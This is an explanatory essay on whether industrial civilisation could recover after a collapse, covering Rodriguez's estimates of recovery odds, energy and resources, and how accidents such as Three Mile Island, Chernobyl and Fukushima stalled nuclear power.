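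Much of the detailed work comes from Lewis Dartnell and Luisa Rodriguez. Dartnell, a British astrobiologist, wrote *The Knowledge* (2014), a popular guide to rebuilding technology from scratch. Rodriguez, a researcher, drew on his book for a long draft that estimates the odds of recovery. Dartnell supervised her work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers would be.

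Recovery depends heavily on how quickly people start again. If they restart within a few years, the engineers and farmers who ran the old systems can run the new ones. Rodriguez studies a harder case, in which nobody restarts within a lifetime and the survivors' descendants live by hunting and gathering. They would have to go through the agricultural and industrial revolutions again.

### People and food

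*Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would leave too few people to continue the species only if it killed almost everyone in every environment humans inhabit. Rodriguez considers disasters that kill between 90% and 99.9% of people. The worst of these would leave about 8 million, roughly as many as were alive when farming began. The population would return to 8 billion in about 700 years if it grew by 1% a year, or about 7,000 years if it grew by 0.1%.

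Eight million people scattered around the world in bands of a few hundred might forget much of what they knew, whereas the same number in one river valley could support schools and workshops. Rodriguez, drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, reasons that most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, and a skill survives because a few turn out better. A small group may have no pupil who surpasses the teacher in a given generation. This is how people on the Torres Islands in the Pacific lost the ability to build seagoing canoes, which left them stuck on their islands.

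Food is a more hopeful case. Survivors would inherit wheat, rice and potatoes, which early farmers had to breed from wild plants over many generations. They would lose factory-made fertiliser, pesticides and, before long, tractor fuel. Many farmers also plant hybrid crops whose saved seed yields poorly, so survivors might need older varieties from seed banks. They could get nitrogen from manure, potassium from wood ash and some phosphorus from crushed bones. Rodriguez thinks that with these fertilisers and crop rotation, farmers could match the results of Britain's agricultural revolution, when one farm worker could feed five other people, which would be enough to support towns.

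Recovery would also depend on the climate remaining suitable for farming. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago. The usual explanation is that crops need a stable, mild climate, so farming should return quickly if the climate stays suitable but may not return at all otherwise. A plant disease could do similar harm. One reader of Rodriguez's draft noted that every early farming civilisation except the Andean one would have been impossible without the grass family, which includes wheat, rice and maize.

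### Rebuilding without easy oil

Survivors would most obviously miss fossil fuels. According to the journalist Tom Chivers, almost all the energy people used in 1800 came from muscles and burning plants, but by 2000 fossil fuels supplied 87% of the energy used. *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit* argues that most modern technology plausibly owes its existence to fossil fuels, since computers, lasers and even bicycles appeared only after their use took hold. But industrialisation has happened only once, and the order of events cannot show whether these technologies could have developed without fossil fuels.

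Dartnell discussed this problem in a 2015 essay for the magazine Aeon. The blog post *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016) reprints his passage on the first steam engines. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 turned less than 1% of the heat from its coal into useful work. Mine owners accepted this because the engine stood beside the pit and burned coal that cost them almost nothing. Engineers built better engines over the following decades. Dartnell asks whether anyone would have run such a wasteful machine long enough to improve it without cheap coal. He also doubts that people could skip straight to the internal combustion engine, whose parts must fit together far more precisely. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* reports his view that a restart without fossil fuels might be possible but would be extremely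 difficult.

Dartnell's essay is about a world in which the coal has gone, though people often cite it as if it described a collapse today. He told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he was imagining a collapse one or two centuries from now, or survivors who lived too far from a usable mine. Easily reached oil is scarce, and he expects that survivors would struggle to get much of it, but plenty of coal remains near the surface in countries such as China and Russia, where people could dig it from open pits.

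Rodriguez gives the example of the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, which in 2018 produced about 100 million tons of coal, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850. Because it is a surface mine, she concludes that survivors could reach the coal without advanced technology. That conclusion is too quick. Oil and coal use have grown together, as the London Review of Books' *More and More and More* emphasises, and the giant Wyoming pits depend on large supplies of diesel. Survivors with shovels would find coal there, but they would have to move an enormous amount of earth to reach most of it, then carry the coal a long way to a city or port. However, British miners in 1850 worked deeper seams by hand, without diesel. It seems likely that a recovering society could mine enough coal to begin with, though it would need more labour than Britain did.

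Charcoal could replace coal in some of its most important uses, but making enough of it would take a lot of land. People smelted iron with charcoal for thousands of years, and *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels* (Lall 2015) highlights Dartnell's example of Brazil, where some modern blast furnaces still burn charcoal from eucalyptus plantations. Suppose a tonne of iron takes three-quarters of a tonne of charcoal, made from about three and a half tonnes of dry wood, and a hectare of managed woodland in a cool climate grows about that much wood a year. Making one tonne of iron a year would then require a hectare of woodland. Britain made about 2 million tonnes of iron in 1850, which would have needed about a tenth of the island. The world now makes about 1.4 billion tonnes of new iron a year, which would need a third of all the forest on Earth.

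Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, pointed out to Dartnell that a small population would have land to spare. Dartnell agreed and added that forests would grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two, but he expected the shortage to return as the population grew. English towns had cut down the woods around them by Elizabethan times, and the rising price of firewood was one reason people turned to coal. Charcoal could therefore support a society's early industry, but probably not much beyond that.

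Dartnell would start with water and wind for mechanical power and electricity. Medieval craftsmen could build mills, and a mill needs only a generator, which is mostly magnets and copper wire, to produce electricity. Rodriguez cites a traditional windmill that produced over 50,000 kilowatt-hours in a year after researchers fitted it with a generator. By her figures, that is slightly more than Europe's total annual energy use per person and just over half of America's. Hydropower could do much more in the right places. Norway built large electrical industries on its rivers after 1900, although it could buy coal and machinery from countries that had already industrialised.

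Solar panels would have to come much later because they need extremely pure silicon, and purifying it takes the kind of industry the panels are supposed to power. Survivors could make mirrors fairly easily and use them to boil water for a steam engine, but Dartnell does not think mirrors could readily supply the concentrated heat needed for cement and smelting.

Together, these replies make it unlikely that a lack of fuel would rule out industry after a first collapse, but more expensive fuel might still hinder recovery. The reader of Rodriguez's draft who raised the loss of the grass family also argued that more expensive energy and minerals could hold economic growth below population growth. All gains would then go into feeding more people, leaving nothing to invest. Most societies before the industrial revolution were in roughly this position.

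### What the ruins would hold

Metals would be easier to find than they were for the first industrial societies. Miners have already dug up the best ores, but most of the metal is still in buildings, cars and cables. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that even badly corroded steel would make a very rich ore after a thousand years, and that a blacksmith could work it with the methods of the 1600s. Scrap aluminium would be even more useful, because a charcoal fire can melt it, whereas extracting aluminium from ore takes a great deal of electricity.

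Survivors who found a good lathe in a ruined factory could skip the work of developing an accurate metal screw thread. Early engineers took 200 to 300 years to perfect one, and machine-builders need one to cut others. But concrete is hard to reuse, and miners have already removed most of the easily collected sulphur from volcanic deposits. Sulphur is used to make sulphuric acid, on which much of chemistry depends. Survivors could also get sulphur from pyrite, a common mineral, but the chemistry is more difficult.

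Knowledge would survive a collapse if people could still find and read it. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 700,000 of them in countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor an alliance with a country that does. Books can last for centuries in a dry climate, but damp destroys them over decades. She estimates that 80,000 libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, although many of them will not be in the dry parts. In the 1940s James Conant, the president of Harvard, was worried enough about losing knowledge to ask his chief librarian about microfilming the essential record of civilisation. The librarian drew up a rough plan for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped it, partly because they expected enough university libraries to survive.

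A library alone would not train people to rebuild industry. Dartnell complains that most technical books explain how to do something with today's tools, while a reader with no tools needs the steps in between. Much practical skill, in surgery and machining for example, is never written down. Having examples to study may not be enough either. Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for centuries without being able to make anything as good. The most valuable knowledge may be the simplest. Dartnell's first choice is the germ theory of disease, from which people would learn to boil water, wash their hands and dig latrines away from wells. These habits would save many lives, and the larger population would preserve more of the harder skills.

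Institutions are the hardest part to judge. Industry needs courts, money and enough trust for strangers to trade, and a collapse, by definition, destroys these over most of the world. The Long Now Foundation quotes the remark that aqueducts and senate buildings "are worthless without a society around them". Rodriguez is more hopeful because religions and legal traditions have outlasted many states. She expects ideas such as the scientific method to survive and speed up recovery more than anything else, but she calls this very speculative.

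### Rodriguez's estimate

Rodriguez uses these judgements to estimate a recovery time. She first estimates how long industrialisation would take if history were rerun from the start of farming, assuming a constant chance each year that the right conditions arise. The average wait is roughly 10,000 years if industrialisation had about a 50% chance of happening by the date it did, and 90,000 years if it had only a 10% chance. She then estimates how much faster or slower people living among the remains of an industrial world would reindustrialise.

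| What would change the speed of recovery | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 |
| Healthier, faster-growing population | 1.1 to 3 |
| Institutions and values | 5 to 10 |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 |
| All of these multiplied together | 2.7 to 90 |

Her best case is about 100 to 3,700 years, which is 10,000 years divided by 90 and by 2.7. Her pessimistic case is 1,000 to 33,000 years, from dividing 90,000 years by the same numbers. These are averages, so an unlucky society could wait several times longer. They also cover only the time until industrialisation starts. Adding the roughly 250 years from then to today's technology hardly changes the long estimates but more than triples the shortest.

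Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, the factor she is least sure about. If that factor were 1, the multipliers would range from 0.5 to 9, and the longest average wait would be about 165,000 years instead of 33,000.

To get from times to odds, Rodriguez supposes that the survivors keep trying until they either industrialise or die out from a natural cause such as an asteroid. Her table of results fits a simple formula. If the average recovery takes *T* years and natural extinction has a chance of 1 in *N* each year, then

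P(recovery) = *N* / (*N* + *T*)

She takes *N* from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. Their limit of 1 in 14,000 a year is very cautious, because it rules out only rates that would have given our species less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long. Ruling out rates that would have given it less than a one-in-ten chance lowers the limit to 1 in 87,000. The same one-in-ten test gives 1 in 870,000 for the genus *Homo*, which has lasted about 2 million years. All three figures are upper bounds, so the true natural rate may well be lower.

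Rodriguez puts the odds of recovery at 97% to 99.99%, using an extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 per year. The lower figure should be about 96.3%, because a wait of 33,000 years for recovery gives 870,000/903,000. Her 97% matches a wait of 30,000 years, apparently because she rounded the lowest multiplier from 2.7 to 3. The choice of extinction rate affects the odds much more than this rounding does.

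| Average recovery time | Extinction rate 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 96% | 79% |
| 33,000 years | 96.3% | 73% | 30% |
| 250,000 years | 78% | 26% | 5% |

The last row is roughly how long our species took to industrialise the first time.

These odds are high mainly because the formula assumes that only natural extinction can stop the recovery. It assigns zero probability to survivors living on without ever industrialising, which is what an unrecoverable collapse would be. If there were a 10% chance that some permanent obstacle blocked industry, the 96.3% would fall to about 87%, and doubts about that obstacle would matter far more than the asteroid rate. The natural extinction rate also excludes hazards that the collapse might leave behind. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that their method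 offers no guarantee about dangers our ancestors never faced, such as biological weapons and man-made climate change.

Rodriguez wrote the draft between October 2019 and April 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that parts were probably badly wrong. By then she thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than the draft suggests, mainly because of extreme climate change, but she did not publish new odds. Warming caused by industry could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to today's level for hundreds of thousands of years. If a hot climate only delayed farming for that long, the bottom row of the table would estimate the odds better than the row above it. If people could never farm well enough to support towns, the formula would not apply.

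Others have thought her too pessimistic about the timing. One reader guessed that survivors could get from hunting and gathering back to industry in about 200 years. He argued that people in the ancient world rarely put much money into invention because they had no idea what it might achieve, whereas a ruler who knew that aeroplanes had once existed would pay for attempts to build one. That is a good reason to expect faster progress than the first time, but the argument is strongest if farming and writing survive. A small band that had lost both would have to grow into a state before anyone could fund such work.

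### One industrial revolution

A more basic objection is that industrialisation may have been a fluke. In the talk *Civilization re-emerging after a catastrophic collapse*, Jebari (2019) compared it with farming. Many societies that had no contact with one another took up farming, so survivors would probably do so again. Industrialisation, however, began only once, in Britain. China and Bengal had large manufacturing sectors and most of the other ingredients that historians usually list, yet neither industrialised on its own. If something rare was also necessary, a second industrial revolution might take a very long time to happen.

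The usual reply is that industry spread too fast to begin twice. Farming began independently on different continents, thousands of years apart, among people who knew nothing of each other's crops. Steam engines reached most of the world within about a century, so any society that might have industrialised on its own in 1900 or 2500 would have got the technology from Britain or its imitators first. We would therefore expect to see only one beginning whether industrialisation is easy or hard, provided a second independent one would have taken more than a century or so. This greatly weakens Jebari's comparison with farming, but it doesn't show that industrialisation is easy.

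If the rate of invention depends on how many people are alive to invent things, industry looks like a harder step than farming. By the rough estimates of the Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, about 9 billion people had been born by 8000 BC, around the time farming began, and another 89 billion by 1750. Measured in years, farming looks harder, because *Homo sapiens* lived for at least 200,000 years before farming and industry followed within about 10,000.

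Historians disagree about how close other societies came to industrialising. Song China between 960 and 1127 had blast furnaces, movable type and water-powered textile machines, and its count of registered households nearly tripled in little more than a century. Some scholars think that growing markets would eventually have produced an industrial revolution there, or in Rome, if events had gone slightly differently. Others argue that Britain needed an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that rewarded invention. Rodriguez's wait of 90,000 years is meant to reflect the second view, but nobody can derive a frequency from one industrial revolution. Unlike Song officials, survivors of a collapse would at least know that industry was possible.

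### Earlier recoveries

Archaeology gives another way to estimate how long recovery would take. Riris and colleagues (2024) used radiocarbon dates from 16 regions to follow the rise and fall of populations over the last 30,000 years. Most declines lasted a few centuries, and the longest about 2,000 years. Regions that had suffered more frequent declines tended to recover faster, which may be a bad sign for the modern world because it has little experience of them.

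In the Near East, farming seems to have taken around 2,000 years to become established after the first attempts. Wand and Hoyer (2024) found that early farming societies typically took about 2,500 years to grow into large, complex states, with much the same pattern in places as far apart as Egypt, China and the Andes. The change from there to a modern economy took roughly another 500 years, counting from around 1500, when the share of people working in farming began to fall in the countries that led the change. These stages add up to about 5,000 years.

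That total is within Rodriguez's range and has the advantage of resting on several cases for the first two stages. But it adds up only transitions that people completed, so it estimates how long a recovery would take under good conditions and leaves open how often one would happen. China, for example, cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in some 50 years, using machines and methods from countries that were already rich. A recovering world would have no such countries to copy.

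Historical collapses are also a less direct guide than they may seem. *Theories and Models* explains that the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity. The fall of the western Roman Empire fits that definition, but people there went on farming and working iron, and Constantinople and much of Asia carried on as before. Civilisational collapse in the sense used here would be far larger.

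The collapse researcher Luke Kemp argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that early states depended on force and taxing grain, and that inequality weakened them long before an invasion or a drought destroyed them. In his account, the fall of a state was often good for the people it had ruled, many of whom were healthier and freer afterwards. *The people's history of collapse* makes a similar point about Rome, whose monuments we remember better than we remember the slaves in its Spanish mines.

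Kemp expects the next collapse to be harder on people than past ones. Roman peasants still knew how to grow food after the empire fell, while most people today depend on distant suppliers for almost everything. Modern states could also use nuclear weapons as they collapse, and a rapidly warming climate would make the aftermath worse. His history weakens the assumption that complex states are always worth restoring. It also gives less reason to think that they would return, since people who were better off without rulers might not be eager to rebuild what rulers had funded.

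### Collapse more than once

Even a successful recovery would not settle the matter, because a rebuilt civilisation could collapse again. Suppose that survivors rebuild industry with probability *r* after each collapse, and that each rebuilt civilisation has a probability *s* of reaching a condition in which no later event can bring it down. Otherwise it collapses and the process begins again. Adding up the chances of succeeding on the first attempt, the second and so on gives

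P(lasting success) = *rs* / (1 − *r*(1 − *s*))

With *r* at 96.3%, the chance of lasting success is 93% if *s* is one half, and 72% if *s* is one tenth. The chance of ultimate failure can therefore be considerable even when the chance of recovery after each collapse is high. Bostrom is still right that an endless cycle is unlikely, but the cycle may end with survivors who can no longer rebuild.

The result gets much worse if each round leaves less to build with. If the chance of recovery falls by a fifth after every collapse, the 93% becomes 74% and the 72% becomes 22%. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but she is much less confident about many times. Coal is the clearest example, since a second industrial civilisation would burn the deposits the first had left. This is one reason to leave easily mined coal in the ground, as the philosopher William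 MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Scrap metal would last longer, though some would be lost to rust and scattering in every round.

Recovering would also mean facing old dangers again. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly chance of an existential catastrophe was perhaps much lower then than it is now, but people who wanted to advance again would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs, heavy emissions and biological hazards a second time. If each such century carried a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, humanity would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten of them.

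If people remembered what happened before a collapse, industrial civilisation would develop differently each time they rebuilt it. A government that knew how close the Cuban missile crisis came to war might agree to limits on nuclear weapons before building thousands of them. But it would also know from the start that the weapons work, and might want them sooner.

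## How one accident can stall a whole industry

An accident can stop an industry from growing even if it damages almost none of the industry's equipment. The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 wrecked one reactor. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, put the average radiation dose to people nearby below what they would get from natural sources in two days. Yet American regulators did not authorise construction of another new reactor until 2012.

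The usual explanation is that an accident frightens people, organised groups turn the fear into political pressure, and governments respond with new rules. The rules raise costs until investors cancel their projects. There is some evidence for each step, but researchers disagree about how much of nuclear power's stall this sequence explains.

### From fear to cancelled plants

Fear is the easiest step to document. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) cites Finnish surveys in which favourable views of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22% after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, while unfavourable views rose from 32% to 44%. But the surge in British newspaper coverage of the accident lasted only about a month. A reactor takes years to plan and build, so fear matters to the industry only if somebody keeps acting on it after most people have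 stopped reading about the accident.

Fear after an accident can have lasting effects through elections. Mehic (2020), in *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout*, compared Swedish municipalities that had received different amounts of radioactive caesium from Chernobyl. After adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power, he found that voters in places with more fallout were more likely to support the anti-nuclear Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy had shut its last reactors by 1990.

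The Shoreham plant on Long Island, near New York, shows how a new rule can let opponents stop a project. After Three Mile Island, American regulators required a workable evacuation plan before a reactor could operate. Suffolk County, where the plant stood, concluded in 1983 that no plan could work and refused to take part in one. Lanouette's *Atomic Energy, 1945–1985* still counted Shoreham among the industry's few successes because its builders had finished it, after 12 years and $4.2 billion. Chernobyl then hardened local opposition. The plant never entered commercial service, and in 1989 its owner agreed to sell it to the state for one dollar.

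Delay is expensive even when a plant does open, because the builder pays interest on money that is earning nothing. If a builder spends evenly over *T* years at an interest rate *r*, the debt at completion is

(e^(*rT*) − 1) / (*rT*)

times the construction cost. At 10% interest the multiplier is 1.45 for a seven-year project and 1.93 for a twelve-year one. The slower plant therefore costs a third more, even if it uses no more concrete or labour. American construction times did rise from about seven years in 1970 to twelve by around 1980, according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, but much of that increase came before the accident.

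### Who made use of Chernobyl

To find out who turned the fear that followed the 1986 Chernobyl accident into policy, Makarin and colleagues counted the reactors operating each year in each of the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. After the accident, the average country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year than before, depending on the statistical model. The drop was 0.7 to 1.2 a year in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors, and at most 0.3 in the others.

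Two other factors could partly explain the drop in the averages. The price of oil roughly halved in the first months of 1986, which made every alternative to oil less attractive. France, one of the biggest builders of reactors, was already getting about two-thirds of its electricity from them and had less need for more.

Makarin and colleagues identified 381 American fossil-fuel companies that gave money to political campaigns between 1979 and 2014. Compared with other firms, their giving rose by about 40% in the election cycle of the Chernobyl accident and 49% over the following decade. It also jumped after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the formula behind them adds one dollar to every donation to include companies that gave nothing, and the results of such formulas depend on the units. After Chernobyl, fossil-fuel companies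 became about four percentage points more likely to donate at all, but those that did donate did not clearly give more.

The researchers then matched donations to about 37,000 votes by members of Congress on nuclear bills. Before Chernobyl, members who received more fossil-fuel money were, if anything, less likely to vote against nuclear power. After Chernobyl, the same members became more likely to vote against it when they received more of that money. The shift was largest on close votes and on the 37 bills that most directly affected nuclear investment. Comparing each member's votes over time controls for fixed differences between members, such as coming from a coal state, but it does not rule out that companies gave money to members who had already begun to change their minds.

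Newspapers showed a similar pattern. The study covered the three largest dailies in each state for several months before and after the accident, and used ChatGPT to sort articles by their attitude to nuclear power. The number of anti-nuclear articles rose by roughly a fifth more at papers where fossil-fuel companies had bought twice as large a share of the advertising before the accident. The companies did not buy significantly more advertising afterward, so the researchers suggest that editors were protecting existing income. However, papers with many oil and coal advertisements probably also had many readers who worked in those industries, which could also explain the difference.

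In Britain, miners' unions sponsored some Labour members of Parliament. After Chernobyl, these members gave about one and a half more anti-nuclear speeches a year than other members, when the average for all members was about one every four years. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such change, and the miners' members did not talk more about hospitals or clean air, which suggests that they were motivated by coal rather than public health. But the increase began only in 1987. That March, shortly after defeating a long miners' strike, the government approved a new reactor at Sizewell, which the miners' allies would have had reason to oppose even without Chernobyl.

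Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that fossil-fuel interests took advantage of the accident, but weaker evidence that they decided the outcome. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier abstract, reports that the slowdown was larger in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. Lobbying could explain this, but countries with plenty of coal also have less need for reactors.

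### The estimate of 318 million lost years of life

Burning coal, oil and gas pollutes the air, so cancelling reactors can harm people's health. Makarin and colleagues used satellite measurements to estimate how much cleaner the air in the nearest city became after a nuclear plant opened, and converted the difference into life expectancy. They estimated about 816,000 years of life for each additional plant. They then multiplied the smallest of their estimated drops in growth by the number of countries and years:

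0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389 reactors

Multiplying 389 reactors by 816,000 years of life per plant gives roughly the reported total of 318 million years of life lost since 1986. This assumes that without Chernobyl the world would have kept adding reactors at the earlier rate for nearly four decades. The total is probably too high, because it counts the health benefit of a whole plant for each reactor, and many plants have several reactors.

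Makarin and colleagues write that the estimate "should not be interpreted literally". Their pollution data start in 2001, and a reactor in the 1980s might have replaced more or less fossil fuel than one does now. They also could not estimate how many people might have died in accidents at the reactors nobody built. But they did find that the slowdown created a safety risk of its own, because with few new plants opening, democracies kept old ones running, and older designs have more accidents. They estimate that Chernobyl left reactors in democracies almost four years older than they would otherwise have been, relative to reactors elsewhere.

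The estimate is still changing. An abstract of the same study in the American Economic Association's *The Political Economy of Clean Energy Transitions and Climate Policy* (2025) gives 380 million years. Makarin's *Working Papers and Selected Work in Progress* lists the study as awaiting a major revision. The claim that losing reactors made the air dirtier and caused deaths is much more certain than either total.

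### Orders fell before the accidents

The biggest problem for the idea that accidents stalled nuclear power is timing, and the answer depends on what one counts.

| What is counted | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for new reactors | United States | Fell from 41 in 1973 to 2 in 1978 and none in 1979 |
| Construction starts | World | In decline since 1975 |
| Operating reactors | World | Rose quickly until about 1985, then much more slowly |

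The order figures come from Time. The figures for construction starts come from *Nuclear Power Worldwide* by Sorge, Kemfert and colleagues (2020), who point out that the decline began before both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues counted operating reactors, a number that rises when a plant connects to the grid, often a decade after the order, and falls when one closes.

The number of operating American reactors would have levelled off at about the time of Chernobyl even without the accident. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s, and they later cancelled every one they ordered between 1975 and 1978. A reactor ordered in 1973 that took 12 years to build would open in 1985. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) took this as proof that Chernobyl ended nuclear construction in the United States, but the levelling-off is better evidence of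 decisions utilities had made ten years earlier.

*Time* attributes the decision to demand for electricity growing more slowly than expected and to construction costs that had more than doubled, partly because of inflation and partly because of tighter rules. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island.

Poberejsky and Gex reply that the other 60% of cancellations came after the accident, and that the kind of cancellation changed. Utilities abandoned 3 reactors during construction before the accident and 32 between 1980 and 1984. Cancelling an order before construction costs little, while abandoning a half-built reactor means losing the money already spent on it. Power Magazine's *Abandoned Nuclear Power Projects (Interactive Map)* puts the cost of projects abandoned by 1983 at $10 billion.

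The two sides are easier to reconcile by looking at the decision a utility had to make. Suppose it has spent $1 billion on a plant, needs another $1 billion to finish it, and expects the finished plant to be worth $1.5 billion. It should finish the plant. If new rules raise the remaining cost to $1.6 billion, it should stop and write off what it has spent. But if demand were growing fast enough to make the plant worth $2.5 billion, the same rules would reduce the gain from finishing, and the utility would still finish. An accident can therefore end projects that a weak market has already made marginal, in which case both the accident and the market are causes.

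Poberejsky and Gex also estimate that the United States would have about 200 more reactors today without Three Mile Island. They used synthetic control, a method that here compares the United States with a weighted mix of other countries. The estimate is probably far too high, because it includes the effects of everything else that later set the United States apart from those countries, including its cheap coal and its private utilities, which had to raise their own money.

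Chernobyl may have mattered more in countries other than the United States, where some governments were still planning new plants. World nuclear capacity still grew after 1986, but more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026). Ukraine had mass protests against nuclear power in 1989, but the newly independent country came to depend on its reactors during an economic crisis, according to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*. The reactors now supply over half its electricity.

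### The regulatory ratchet

Critics of nuclear regulation often describe it as a ratchet, meaning that safety rules tighten after accidents and rarely loosen. The incentives make this plausible. A regulator who approves a reactor that melts down will be blamed for it, but if a regulator delays a reactor and people breathe coal smoke instead, nobody can identify which of them died because of the delay.

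Stricter safety rules add the most cost when they arrive during construction. Workers may have to tear out pipes that met the old standard while interest builds up on the money already spent. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that such changes had multiplied the cost of American reactors during the 1970s and early 1980s. Politics may also have raised costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. The comparison with coal is useful because wages and interest rates should have affected both kinds of plant, but it is only suggestive, since states differ in many other ways.

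Rules were not the only reason costs rose. In 2020 Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the cost of American reactors item by item and found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Some of those expenses may have come from coping with new rules, but others came from poor management. Poberejsky and Gex give the example of a utility in Washington State that tried to build five reactors of three different designs at once and ended up with one of the largest municipal bond defaults in American history.

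China has strict safety standards too. It stopped approving new reactors after Fukushima, and when it resumed in 2012 it required more advanced designs. Yet Deep Policy Lab's *Can China Break the ‘Cost Curse’ of Nuclear Power?* (2025) reports that China has cut construction costs through industrial policy. Makarin and colleagues say that recent Chinese reactors took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each, while the estimate for two reactors in the US state of Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion. Lower wages and state finance explain part of the gap. But if a country can tighten its rules and still build cheaply, safety does not make the American increase unavoidable.

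The rules also had benefits. American reactors ran at only about 60% of their capacity until 1985 and at about 90% by 2000, and some of that improvement probably came from the better training and maintenance that followed Three Mile Island. Plants are safer and sell more electricity when they break down less often.

Recent events show that strict nuclear rules can be loosened again. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed four executive orders calling for faster testing and licensing of reactors, according to SAN's *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again*. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* objects that the government is lowering safety thresholds to supply electricity to AI companies. Lovering supports nuclear power but worries in *When Power Becomes a Liability* that political pressure on the regulator, including the firing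 of a commissioner, could turn the public against nuclear power again. If she is right, loosening the rules carelessly would restart the chain of reactions, with less public trust than before.

### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

Fukushima is the clearest case of an accident changing policy directly, because governments acted before rising costs could stall the industry. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Japanese plant's cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Three days later the German government cancelled its plan to let reactors run longer. Within three months, well before investigators had explained the accident, it had committed to closing all of Germany's reactors by 2022.

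Germany was unusually ready to react this way. It had a large anti-nuclear movement and had already decided in the early 2000s to phase out its reactors. The government had postponed the phase-out as recently as 2010, so it could return to an existing plan.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) studied what replaced the electricity Germany lost when it closed about half its reactors. As Makarin and colleagues summarise the results, power companies burned more fossil fuel and local air pollution rose significantly. The cost to society was three to eight billion euros a year. This estimate is firmer than the global one for Chernobyl because it concerns existing reactors that would otherwise have kept running, and doesn't require guessing how many might have been built. Whether the closures were a mistake still depends on the chance of a German meltdown and the damage it would do. If keeping the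 reactors open was worth three to eight billion euros a year, the yearly probability of a trillion-euro accident would have to be at least 0.3% to 0.8% to justify closing them.

Japan suspended all its reactors, which had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. But it imports nearly all its fossil fuel, and it has since restarted more than a dozen reactors. Elsewhere, governments that had turned away from nuclear power are reconsidering it. *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026) connects the latest revival to war in the Middle East. Taiwan, however, completed its nuclear phase-out in 2025.

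### Airships, gene therapy and airliners

People who warn that an accident could end a technology often mention the *Hindenburg*, a German passenger airship that caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937. The fire killed 36 people, and newsreel footage spread around the world. Commercial passenger airship service effectively ended afterward.

But airships were already losing to aeroplanes. Britain had given up on them after the crash of the R101 killed 48 people in 1930, and the US Navy had lost two of its largest airships by 1935. Pan American was carrying passengers across the Pacific by flying boat in 1936, and began flying them across the Atlantic in 1939. Its Atlantic crossing took little more than a day, while the *Hindenburg* usually took more than two. The *Hindenburg*'s owners finished a sister ship but could not get non-flammable helium from the United States, which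 refused to sell it to Nazi Germany. Without the fire, airships might have carried passengers for a few more years, but they probably could not have competed with the long-range aeroplanes of the 1940s.

Gene therapy, which treats disease by changing or adding genes, recovered from a widely publicised death. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer with a liver disorder, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Regulators found that the researchers had broken the trial's safety rules, and suspended the university's gene therapy trials. Within a few years, five of 20 boys treated with gene therapy for a severe immune disorder in Paris and London developed leukaemia, although the treatment gave most of the 20 working immune systems.

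Investors lost interest, but academic researchers continued, often with public money, and developed safer viruses for carrying genes into cells. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012, and in 2017 the United States approved its first for an inherited disease. The deaths contributed to a delay of perhaps a decade, though some of it would have happened anyway because the early methods did not work well enough.

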